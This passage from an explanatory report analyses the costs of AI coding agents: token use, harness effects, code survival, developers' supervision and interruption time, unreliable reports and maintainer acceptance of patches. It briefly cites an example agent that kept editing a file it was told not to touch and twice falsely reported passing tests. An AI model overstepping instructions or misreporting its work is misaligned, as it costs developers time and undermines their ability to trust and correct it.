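The first remedy was CodeGraph, a searchable index of a project's code. Testing showed that an agent can commit fewer wasteful acts and still cost more. CodeGraph cut Claude Code's rereading by more than 75 percent, but the cost per task rose by 8 to 12 percent. CodeGraph's answers were long, and the main agent now did the searching that cheaper subagents had done before. Across the eight combinations of setup and benchmark, CodeGraph produced four robust cost increases and no robust savings.

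The most successful remedy was a set of seven general rules that the researchers wrote themselves and added to the agent's instructions. Under these rules, the agent had to state a hypothesis before searching, reuse what it had already read, revise existing scripts, and rerun tests only when the code or the evidence had changed. Costs fell robustly in six of the eight combinations, by 8 to 42 percent. The only robust drop in the success rate was 1.5 percentage points. Rules that the models derived from their own recorded runs saved at most 22 percent, and most of that saving disappeared once the cost of deriving the rules was spread over the 300 test tasks.

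The largest saving came from mini-SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.6, where the cost per task fell from about $0.64 to $0.37 and the success rate hardly changed. The three behaviors had accounted for only about 21 percent of this setup's cost in the first set of tasks, so the rules must have prevented other work too. This is partly because skipping an action shortens the conversation that the harness keeps resending, and skipping a test run also saves the reasoning about its output. But the rules also included a general instruction to break out of unproductive loops, and the experiment does not show how much of the saving came from that.

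### Cost per solved task

An agent that gives up immediately uses very few tokens, so its cost has to be considered alongside its success rate. Cost per solved task combines the two by dividing the spending on all attempts by the number that succeeded. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposed this measure, describes it as the expected cost of a correct solution, and compares it with the cost of hiring a human expert.

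If an average attempt costs c and a share p of attempts succeed, the cost per solved task is c/p. The first 300 tasks in the study by Hu and colleagues give these figures:

| Setup | Cost per attempt | Solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | $0.520 | 76.67% | $0.68 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | $0.554 | 74.33% | $0.75 |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | $0.365 | 72.67% | $0.50 |
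| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | $0.102 | 65.67% | $0.16 |

By this measure, the Qwen setup costs less than a quarter as much as Claude Code. But it leaves 103 of the 300 tasks unsolved, compared with 70 for Claude Code, and the measure includes no cost for those failures beyond the tokens they used.

Suppose that a person has to finish every task the agent fails, at a cost of h dollars each. The average cost of getting a task done is then c + (1 − p)h. The two setups cost the same when

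0.520 + 0.2333h = 0.102 + 0.3433h

which gives h = 0.418 / 0.11 = $3.80. Over the 300 tasks, Claude Code costs $125.40 more and leaves 33 fewer failures, so each avoided failure costs $3.80. If a failure costs the person more than that, Claude Code is the cheaper choice. At an assumed $60 an hour, $3.80 pays for less than four minutes.

The break-even point is approximate. When Hu and colleagues repeated the Qwen setup's runs on other tasks, its success rate varied with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. If the gap between the two setups were 8 points instead of 11, the break-even point would be $5.23, and at 14 points it would be $2.99. The break-even point also depends on what happens to the failed tasks. If the person only finds and discards the failures, the fair comparison is total cost (including h) per solved task, and the break-even point falls to about $2.39.

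Trying again would avoid the human cost only if attempts were independent and recognizing a failure took no work. An agent with a success rate of 65.67 percent would then need only about one and a half attempts per success. In practice, an agent often fails the same task again. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran unchanged setups on 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, and typically only 13 percent of the outcomes changed, whether from failure to success or the reverse.

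Cost per solved task also leaves out the developer's work in correcting an agent that eventually succeeds. It would include the tokens from Agent A's three extra turns, but not the time the developer spent getting the agent to restore `settings.py`.

### How much the harness matters

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses (also called scaffolds) on 50 command-line tasks, once each. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the OpenCode harness used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose used about 28,000, a 40-fold difference. The gap was similar with MiniMax M2.5. Success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses with the same model, and most of those differences could be due to chance. OpenCode averaged 2.0 to 2.16 idle steps per task, and Goose averaged 0.2 to 0.3.

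Vats and Golev describe the idle steps as a burden on the user, who has to wait for them and may have to read them. But two idle steps in a run of 22 to 27 steps cannot explain much of a 40-fold difference in tokens.

A likelier explanation is that the harnesses count tokens differently. Goose's figures work out to roughly 500 to 750 tokens per step. Liu and Han found that even mini-SWE-agent, the lightest of their three harnesses, sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, before any code or conversation. Goose's total therefore almost certainly omits some of the text the model received. Vats and Golev list token accounting as one possible contributor, but they still treat the 40-fold ratio as robust. The evidence does not support their conclusion that it means about 40 times the spending.

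Liu and Han offer a better estimate. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. For five of the models, they calculated costs at list prices, counting cached input, uncached input and output separately. The most expensive harness cost 8 percent more per attempt than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. A task solved with GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. OpenCode, the most expensive harness in the study by Vats and Golev, was the cheapest here for three of the five models.

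The number of tokens a run uses depends on how much fixed text the harness sends, how much of the history it keeps and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with each step, 20 times as many as mini-SWE-agent. Yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses, because the model took 141 steps there and 104 in Claude Code.

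Switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the tasks with the same harness, though a few combinations of model and harness did differ in success rate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* similarly attributes 0.3 percent of the variation in outcomes to the harness, but one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

In a count of failed commands, some harness faults would be easy to mistake for the model's clumsiness. Zeng and colleagues found that three harnesses started the command line in the wrong Python environment on SWE-bench Verified, so imports failed and the agents kept retrying. Counts of waste therefore measure a model and harness together, and researchers who want to compare two models should run both in the same harness.

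### How much of the code survives

In real sessions there are no hidden tests to divide the cost by. SWE-chat offers another yardstick, the code that the developer committed. Baumann and colleagues replay every file edit the agent made and track each line it wrote. They then calculate two rates:

- Coding efficiency is the number of agent lines in the commit divided by all the lines the agent wrote, including those it later replaced itself.
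- Code survival rate is the number of agent lines in the commit divided by the agent lines still present when the agent finished.

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, replaces 8 of them itself, and the user commits 60 of the remaining 92. Coding efficiency is 60 percent and the survival rate is 65 percent. Agent A's repeated additions to `settings.py` would lower its coding efficiency, but they would not lower its survival rate if Agent A had removed them itself.

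Across SWE-chat, coding efficiency was 59.4 percent and the survival rate was 65.4 percent. Most of the loss came from users, who deleted about 30 percent of what the agents wrote. A manual check of 100 deletions, to see whether the code had moved elsewhere in a different form, found that the code from 92 did not reappear in the commit at all. A deleted line may still have been useful, for example as a temporary test or a first draft that showed the user what to ask for.

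Coding efficiency was only 44.3 percent in the April 2026 release of the data. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of projects also more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85 to 69 percent, so that figure and the later one come from different mixes of users and tools.

In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, 69.9 percent of its net output survived, compared with 62.6 percent in collaborative sessions. The agents may have done better work in the vibe coding sessions, or the users may have looked less closely. If a user commits everything unread, the agent's survival rate is 100 percent, whatever the quality of the code. Vibe coding sessions introduced about three times as many security warnings per committed line as collaborative ones, which fits the second explanation.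 But users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session, so those who were vibe coding were not simply accepting everything.

The definition of vibe coding also favors high survival. If a user rewrites more than a few of the agent's lines by hand before committing, the session counts as collaborative and is excluded from the vibe-coding group.

### The trouble with cost per line

Baumann and colleagues also divide the cost of each session's tokens by the number of lines committed. The median cost per 100 committed lines was $2.71 for vibe coding, $1.33 when the human wrote all the committed code, and $0.92 for collaborative sessions. They take this as a sign that collaboration is more efficient and that the push toward full autonomy may be counterproductive.

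The main problem is that the denominator includes lines written by people. If an agent writes 100 lines for $2, the cost is $2 per 100 lines. If it writes 50 lines for $1 and the developer types the other 50, the cost falls to $1 per 100 lines, although the agent still cost $2 per 100 lines that it wrote. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the developer's time. In the human-only sessions, the figure is the cost of the agent's advice divided by the number of lines people wrote.

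The researchers found that vibe coding still cost more per line after they adjusted for the type of request and project. But that analysis used the same denominator, so it cannot show whether the agent wasted more work or the person did less of the work.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of how much got done. At Claude Code's average of $0.52 per attempt in the benchmark runs, a one-line fix would cost $52 per 100 lines, and a 200-line addition would cost $0.26 per 100 lines. A long search that ends in a small, correct change therefore looks more wasteful than a page of quickly written boilerplate. An agent could also improve its score by copying a function instead of reusing it, which would leave the next developer with two functions to maintain.

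## Counting the person's time and attention

If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, one minute costs $1, almost twice the $0.52 average cost of running Claude Code on a benchmark task. The time a developer loses to a small misbehavior can therefore be worth much more than the tokens it uses. That time is harder to count than tokens, because a session log records what a person typed but almost nothing about what they read, checked or put aside.

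### The parts of supervision time

Supervision time is the minutes a person spends instructing, watching, checking and correcting an agent. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes this work as a loop. The developer plans the request, monitors the agent and reviews the result, usually in several passes. If something is wrong, the developer either prompts the agent again or fixes the code by hand. Both lead to another review, but a new prompt also leads to more monitoring first.

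A correction therefore takes more time than writing the message. After each of the three corrections to Agent A, the developer had to wait again and read another set of changes. The agent is not always at fault. One participant said that most re-prompting happens "because I didn't communicate something."

A full count also includes the time a person needs to get back into other work after the agent interrupts it.

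| Part | Possible measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | Keystroke logs | Thinking before typing |
| Waiting | Start and end of each agent turn | Whether the person waited or did something else |
| Reading and checking | Screen recordings that the person labels afterward | Checks away from the screen, and anything the person forgets |
| Correcting | Times of corrective messages, edits in the code editor | Time spent working out what went wrong |
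| Resuming other work | Time until the first edit, diaries | The difference between remembering old work and planning new work |

Message timestamps are the easiest source of data on the person's time because every harness records them. But the gap between the agent's last output and the user's next message may contain ten minutes of careful reading or a coffee break. Discarding all long gaps would remove the most thorough reviews along with the coffee breaks.

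Baumann and colleagues used timestamps to calculate session time per 100 committed lines. The median was 5.5 minutes when the user and the agent both wrote code, and 10.7 minutes when the agent wrote practically all of it. These figures closely tracked the agents' running time, so they probably reflect how long the agents ran more than how hard the people worked. They also leave out any coding the user did before or after the session.

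Diaries can cover work outside the log, but people only write down what they notice. Someone might record an afternoon lost to a broken build but omit twenty half-minute pauses. Writing the entries also interrupts the person's work.

A count of messages would miss supervision that involves no message, such as approving the agent's actions or watching it work. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also stopped the agent mid-turn more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have replaced approving each action with watching the agent work.

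In a sample of 500,000 user interruptions, users stopped Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, because it was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17 percent, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7 percent.

### Where programmers' time went with Copilot

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) breaks down a programmer's time with an AI tool in unusual detail, though it predates coding agents. The study covers GitHub Copilot as of August 2022, when the tool suggested the next piece of code while the programmer typed. The researchers gave 21 people at a large organization a programming task of up to 20 minutes. Immediately afterward, each participant watched a recording of their own screen and labeled every stretch between two Copilot events with one of 12 activities, which the researchers call CodeRec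 User Programming States (CUPS).

Checking suggestions took the most time, at 22.4 percent of the average session. Writing new functionality took 14.1 percent, and waiting for suggestions took 4.2 percent. All the activities specific to Copilot, including writing prompts and editing suggestions, added up to 51.5 percent.

That figure doesn't measure the net time lost, since without Copilot the participants would have spent some of the same time writing the code themselves. Seventeen of the 21 believed Copilot had made them faster, but the study had no group working without it, so there is no way to tell from it whether they were right.

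The more lasting result is that programmers sometimes check a suggestion after accepting it. Copilot records when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted it, but the time between the two leaves out these later checks. Participants sometimes accepted a suggestion first to see it in color or to see where it led. For these suggestions, the average checking time rose from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds once the researchers included the later checks. Participants later edited 53 percent of these suggestions, compared with 18 percent of those they had checked first.

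The same mistake is easy to make with agents. A developer who approves an edit may only want the agent to continue, and may read the code an hour later before committing it. If timing stops at approval, the measured checking time will be too low.

The percentages don't carry over to agents. Copilot produced a few lines within seconds, in the file the programmer was already looking at, whereas an agent can change a dozen files while the programmer looks elsewhere. The labeling method could be used on agent sessions, but it is laborious. An hour-long appointment produced about 12 minutes of coding on average, and participants could not label 6.5 percent of the session time, mostly because the video was unclear. The researchers also kept the tasks short so participants would remember what they had been thinking, and remembering would be difficult over a full day with an agent.

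### What interruptions cost

A developer who does other work while the agent runs has to stop that work whenever the agent needs an answer. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) tested how such interruptions affect office work. They had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a human resources manager returning from vacation to a full inbox. Everyone answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" telephoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question, either about human resources or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

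Mark and colleagues found that people finished faster when interrupted, not counting the time spent on the questions that interrupted them. They took 20.3 minutes with related questions, 20.6 with unrelated ones and 22.8 without any. Interrupted people made about as many errors and wrote slightly shorter emails. But their stress ratings were higher, at more than 9 on a 20-point scale compared with 6.9 without interruptions, and they also reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. The researchers suggest that people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose.

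The stress result may well apply to agents that finish a turn every minute or two, since the rhythm is similar. The gain in speed is less likely to carry over. An email takes a minute or two and then needs no more thought, whereas a programmer halfway through a change has to remember what is left to do. Counting hot dogs is also easier than judging an agent's work. And the participants kept up the pace for only about 20 minutes per condition, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could do so all day.

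In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analyzed about 10,000 sessions recorded in 2005 from 85 programmers doing their normal work. A session is a stretch of activity in the code editor that ends with a break of at least 15 minutes. They measured "edit lag", the time from the start of a session to the first change in the code.

People made their first edit within a minute in only 10 percent of the sessions that contained any editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30 percent. When they continued in the last function they had changed, 35 percent made an edit within a minute, compared with 16 percent when they looked at other parts of the code first.

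These times are an upper bound on how long programmers took to resume a task. The recordings do not show whether a programmer was remembering an old task or thinking about a new one, and Parnin and Rugaber suspect that many of the longest lags were spent debugging. The recordings also cover only the editor, so a programmer who seemed to be on a break may have been searching for example code.

The study starts counting after 15 minutes of inactivity, so it doesn't cover a developer who looks away for 90 seconds to answer an agent. It is more relevant to someone who comes back after a long agent run. Even then, another measure would have to replace edit lag, because a developer who delegates all the coding may never make an edit.

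Other estimates of how long people take to resume work after an interruption vary widely. According to Parnin and Rugaber, laboratory experiments typically time the first physical response, such as a mouse click, and find delays of seconds. A study of several software companies found that developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover. These studies measure different things, since a person can click something long before remembering their plan. An estimate of the time lost to an agent's interruptions should therefore try several recovery times instead of relying on one.

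Reminders seem to help. In laboratory experiments, visible cues as slight as the position of the mouse pointer shortened the delay. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes. An agent's closing message can serve as a note on the agent's task, but it does not help the developer remember what else they were working on.

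### Waiting or switching

Whether a developer should do other work while the agent runs depends on how long the turn lasts. Suppose the developer needs two minutes to get back into the other work and one minute to get back into the agent's task. Switching then takes three minutes, so for any shorter turn it is better to wait.

Most turns are shorter than that. In SWE-chat, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and 90 percent lasted less than a minute and a half. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the median was about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent of turns lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. A few developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described runs of 15 to 25 minutes for prototypes or other extended tasks.

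A misbehavior can therefore waste the developer's time even if it adds nothing to the agent's total running time. With the switching times above, a single nine-minute turn leaves the developer six minutes for other work. If the agent stops twice for unnecessary confirmations, the same nine minutes become three turns of three minutes each, all too short for the developer to do anything useful.

### Running several agents

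Robotics researchers studied a similar problem with people who operate several robots at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time:

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

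If a developer needs four minutes to read an agent's result, check it and write the next message, and the agent then works alone for 12 minutes, her fan-out is (4 + 12) / 4 = 4. She deals with four agents in turn, and the first is ready again when she finishes with the fourth, 16 minutes after she started. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead divide the time a robot is active by the interaction time. If her agents are idle while she deals with them, this gives 12 / 4 = 3, the number working at any moment.

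Now suppose the agents' reports are unreliable and she needs an extra minute to check each one. Fan-out falls to (5 + 12) / 5 = 3.4. More importantly, she can handle only 12 rounds an hour instead of 15, so the extra minute reduces her output by a fifth.

A high fan-out is not always good. If the agents took 24 minutes to do the same work, fan-out would rise from 4 to 7, but the developer would still complete 15 rounds an hour and would have three more agents to keep track of. Olsen and Goodrich make the same point about robots, whose neglect time rises if they move more slowly. For a developer who is already fully occupied, interaction time per finished task is more useful than fan-out.

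A second agent adds little when turns are of typical length. If a turn lasts 45 seconds and the developer needs a minute to read the result and reply, fan-out is 1.75.

The formula also gives optimistic estimates. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving simulated robots a goal and timing them until they stopped making progress. These times were far longer than in actual use, because operators stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead and gave shorter tasks to robots they distrusted. An agent's running time on a benchmark, where nobody can step in, would overstate its neglect time for the same reasons.

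Interaction time grows with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command, and the first two take longer with more robots. In later work, Crandall and Cummings (2007) assume that the robots perform independent tasks. This assumption often fails for coding agents working on the same project, since one agent may change a function that another is using, and the developer then has to reconcile their work.

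### The effect of expertise

The same agent can also need different amounts of supervision from different people. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the specific task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. A novice's message typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's.

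Experts thus get more work from each message, but they also have more to read. Reading 3,200 words at 240 words a minute would take over 13 minutes, compared with two and a half minutes for the novice's 600. Few people read all of an agent's output, much of which is code, but the difference shows why counting messages is a poor substitute for measuring time.

Part of the gap comes from differences in the tasks. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the five-point scale was associated with 9 percent more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41 percent more actions, far less than the raw increase from five to 12.

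Experts' sessions also ended better. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user appeared to have reached their goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15 percent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher had them in 28 to 33 percent. When a session ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent of everyone else.

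The ratings may exaggerate the effect of expertise, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A person who became confused because a session was failing could therefore look like a novice. Still, the differences are large enough that a comparison of two agents should use people with similar expertise. Otherwise, the agent with the more expert users will seem to need less steering.

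### When an agent should ask

In the same data, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude made the rest. When a request leaves such a decision open, an agent can guess or ask.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the extra cost if it is wrong, and *q* the cost of a question, including the user's time to read it, answer it and get back to other work. Guessing costs *pL* on average, and asking costs *q*. If the answer settles the matter, the agent should ask when

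*pL* > *q*, or equivalently *p* > *q*/*L*.

Suppose the developer who asked for pagination and got a list that keeps loading spent ten minutes noticing the mistake, explaining it and reviewing the new version, and would have spent one minute answering a question. If the agent saw more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong, it should have asked. If the developer had already turned to other work, so that answering took four minutes, the threshold would have been 40 percent. This favors asking early, while the developer is still paying attention, and putting several questions into one message.

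If an answer would settle the matter only half the time, the threshold for asking doubles. The agent can reduce the harm from a wrong guess by stating its assumption at the top of its report, so the developer sees it before reading the code. If the answer may be in the project's files, the agent should look there first, since its tokens usually cost less than the developer's time. For an action that is hard to undo, *L* is so large that even a small doubt justifies a question.

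The rule applies only when there is real doubt. Agent A had no reason to ask whether it could edit `settings.py`, because the developer had already told it not to.

Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0 to 3.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. Users interrupted it more often. Anthropic's study of autonomy found the opposite, that Claude asked more often than users interrupted it. Users in that study interrupted in roughly 5 to 9 percent of turns, so Claude presumably asked in more than 5 percent.

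Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising and do not explain it. Their data come mostly from later months, and their open-source developers may differ from Anthropic's users in general. The two research teams may also have counted different things. Of the stops in Anthropic's sample, 35 percent were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21 percent to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 12 percent to request passwords or access, 11 percent to ask for approval, and only 13 percent to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The rate would be much lower if a classifier counted only stops to clarify a request.

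Anthropic also found that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The rule would recommend this, because there are more ways to guess wrong on a complex task and a wrong guess wastes more work. But the overall pattern does not show that Claude asked at the right moments, and Anthropic notes that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

The episodes that Tang and colleagues extracted allow a rough calculation of whether 3 percent is too low. In 15.4 percent of them, the agent had filled a gap in the request wrongly. There were 5.1 episodes per 100 command-line turns, so if the share is the same on the command line, the agent makes about 0.8 wrong guesses per 100 turns. If the times from the pagination example apply, those guesses waste eight minutes per 100 turns. The agent could therefore ask up to eight extra one-minute questions without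 taking more of the person's time overall, but only if they prevented every wrong guess.

The true number of wrong guesses is probably higher, because the episodes leave out small slips and anything the developer never noticed. So Claude Code may well ask too rarely, but the 3 percent figure doesn't prove it. Proving it would require finding the turns in which the agent had good reason for doubt and checking how often it asked in those.

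### The cost of an unreliable report

A person can use a similar calculation to decide whether to check an agent's report. Suppose checking takes two minutes and relying on a false report wastes an hour. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance that the report is false exceeds one in 30.

A developer who has found one false report among the last 50 would estimate a 2 percent chance that the next one is false, and would not check it. If that report is also false, her count rises to two in 51, or 3.9 percent, and she starts checking. She then needs nine true reports in a row to bring the rate back down to one in 30. At two minutes per report, she spends 18 minutes checking, in addition to any harm the false report itself caused.

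A false report takes more of a newcomer's time. If the first five reports a person receives are true and the sixth is false, their estimate of how often reports are false rises to one in six. Bringing it down to one in 30 takes 24 more true reports, or 48 minutes of checking.

Real people don't keep such tallies. They may forgive a false report quickly or never trust the agent again. The robot operators who stepped in early show that distrust can take up attention, but their experiment did not measure how much checking one failure causes. The example shows that an evaluation would miss much of the person's lost time and attention if it counted only the turn in which the false report occurred.

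How long a check takes depends partly on what the report contains. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an agent's work a reader can reconstruct from its reports. Agents worked on 37 SWE-bench Verified tasks in four steps: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risks. After each step, a language model wrote questions about what happened, such as which attempts had failed. The same model then tried to answer them from different records of the work, starting afresh each time.

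The model answered 52.0 percent of the 4,799 questions correctly from the agent's reports alone, 73.6 percent with everything that had appeared in the terminal, and 92.7 percent with the full record, including the agent's reasoning. After the last step of 30 tasks in which the fix passed the hidden tests, the model's accuracy was still 34.8 percentage points lower with the reports than with the full record. In one of these tasks, the agent had noticed that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices under certain conditions, but its reports did not explain this.

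So a developer who distrusts a report often can't check it by reading it more carefully. The terminal output was almost four times as long as the reports and still left about a quarter of the questions unanswered. Asking the agent works better, since agents correctly answered 93.6 percent of questions about their own work. But the developer has to know what to ask, and after a false report she has reason to doubt the answers too.

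Rewriting reports can help, as can lengthening them. When Xu and colleagues had the reports rewritten from the full record at about the same total length, the share of correct answers rose by about eight points. Two human annotators estimated that more than half of the gap involved matters that the report had mentioned, but in too little detail to answer the question.

The study measures omissions rather than false claims, and its readers were language models. A developer may not need to know about every failed attempt, but the gap was still 36.1 points among the questions that two models both considered relevant to supervision. How many minutes a person loses to these omissions is unknown.

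The harness could make some claims much faster to check. If it ran the tests itself and displayed the result next to the agent's message, a check might take five seconds instead of two minutes, and the developer could check all 50 reports in about four minutes. This would have exposed both of Agent A's false test reports immediately. It would not help with a claim that all ten items on a list are in place, unless a test covers each item.

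## Costs that appear after the session

The session log ends when the developer accepts the agent's work, but reviewers still have to check the change, users have to run it, and the next person who edits it has to understand it. A mistake the developer missed takes up their time at each of these points.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In an open-source project, a contributor submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it into the main version or asks for revisions. In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a test of how often maintainers would merge code that passes SWE-bench Verified.

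Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs of five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub in private copies of their projects, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

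Maintainers also disagree with one another about what is good enough. To measure this, METR had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68 percent. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 percent.

After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Together, the two gaps imply that the maintainers would have merged just under 40 percent of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68 percent of the human ones.

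The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68 percent figure. With only 47 patches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent. The adjusted gap would remain across that range, but its size could be anywhere from about 17 to 30 points.

Maintainers could reject a patch for not properly solving the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor quality, such as verbose code or ignoring the project's standards. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly solving the issue. With Claude Opus 4, acceptance hardly rose, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

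Only some of these reasons point to misbehavior. A patch that fails to solve the issue shows a lack of ability that the tests missed but better ones could catch. Ignoring conventions visible throughout the project is closer to low-grade misbehavior, and a test of the program's output will rarely detect it.

METR made the review easier for the models by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. On the other hand, the maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches.

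A more important caveat is that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise after review. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of meeting maintainers' standards. A rejection means the patch needed at least one more round, which could be anything from a one-line comment to a rewrite. Models later than Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also do better. METR found some evidence that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when it included only models that were the best of their time.

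### Minutes to repair a passing patch

METR estimated the length of that extra round in August 2025, using one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent running the model attempted 18 issues from METR's randomized trial of AI tools, all from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38 percent of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes.

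Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes per patch to make these four usable, and at least 15 minutes for any of them. At $60 an hour, 26 minutes of work costs $26, which is 50 times the $0.52 average cost of a benchmark attempt with Claude Code. All four patches lacked adequate tests for major parts of the new code. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, two had other quality problems, and one got the core function wrong even though it passed.

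Estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes across all 15 patches, which works out to about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed the tests. The 4 that passed still needed an average of about 26 minutes of repair, 22 minutes less than those that failed. A completion benchmark would score a passing patch as a full success and a failing patch as a complete failure.

METR's estimates cover only four patches, and METR calls them very rough. The people who made the estimates had not written the original fixes, and both projects have high standards for tests and documentation, which many private projects lack. The estimates also assume that a person does the repairs. A developer could instead tell the agent that the documentation is missing and spend her time checking what it writes.

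### The reviewers' load

Someone other than the person who ran the agent often has to reject or repair its patch. In a company, this may be a colleague or a team lead. In an open-source project, it is a maintainer, who had no say in whether the contributor used an agent.

Industry reports from October 2026 suggest this load is growing, but they give little information about its size. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian in which engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) describes a JetBrains report in which teams complained of pressure on reviews.

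CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code, examined more than 22 million runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), reports that daily activity on feature branches, where developers keep unfinished work, had grown 40 percent since the first quarter, but most teams were not delivering correspondingly faster. This would be expected if agents start work faster than people can review it, although CircleCI has a commercial interest in the conclusion that teams need better automated checks.

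Review hours are a poor measure of this burden. Suppose a maintainer reviews 100 changes a month at ten minutes each, and agents double the number of changes. She can work almost 17 more hours, or she can spend five minutes on each change. If she spends five minutes, her review hours don't rise, but defects she would otherwise have caught turn up later. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company responded by reviewing its quality and reliability controls.

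The load probably also depends on who is using the agent. A 2026 paper by Asdaque and colleagues states its finding in its title, *Novice developers produce larger review overhead for project maintainers while vibe coding*. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) cite it in *SlopCodeBench* and also note from earlier studies that agents write unnecessary methods that reviewers routinely remove. A contributor who cannot tell that a method is unnecessary leaves that judgment to the maintainer.

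### Failures after release

DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, has studied how teams deliver software for more than a decade. It has two measures of how often a deployment, the release of a new version to users, goes wrong. Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, gives the current definitions:

- Change fail rate is the share of deployments that require immediate intervention, usually a rollback to the previous version or an urgent fix.
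- Deployment rework rate is the share of deployments that the team had not planned and made because of an incident in production.

If four of a team's 50 deployments in a month need immediate repair and three are unplanned fixes, its change fail rate is 8 percent and its deployment rework rate is 6 percent. DORA added the rework rate in 2024 to test its researchers' hypothesis that the change fail rate was a proxy for how much rework a team had to do (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*).

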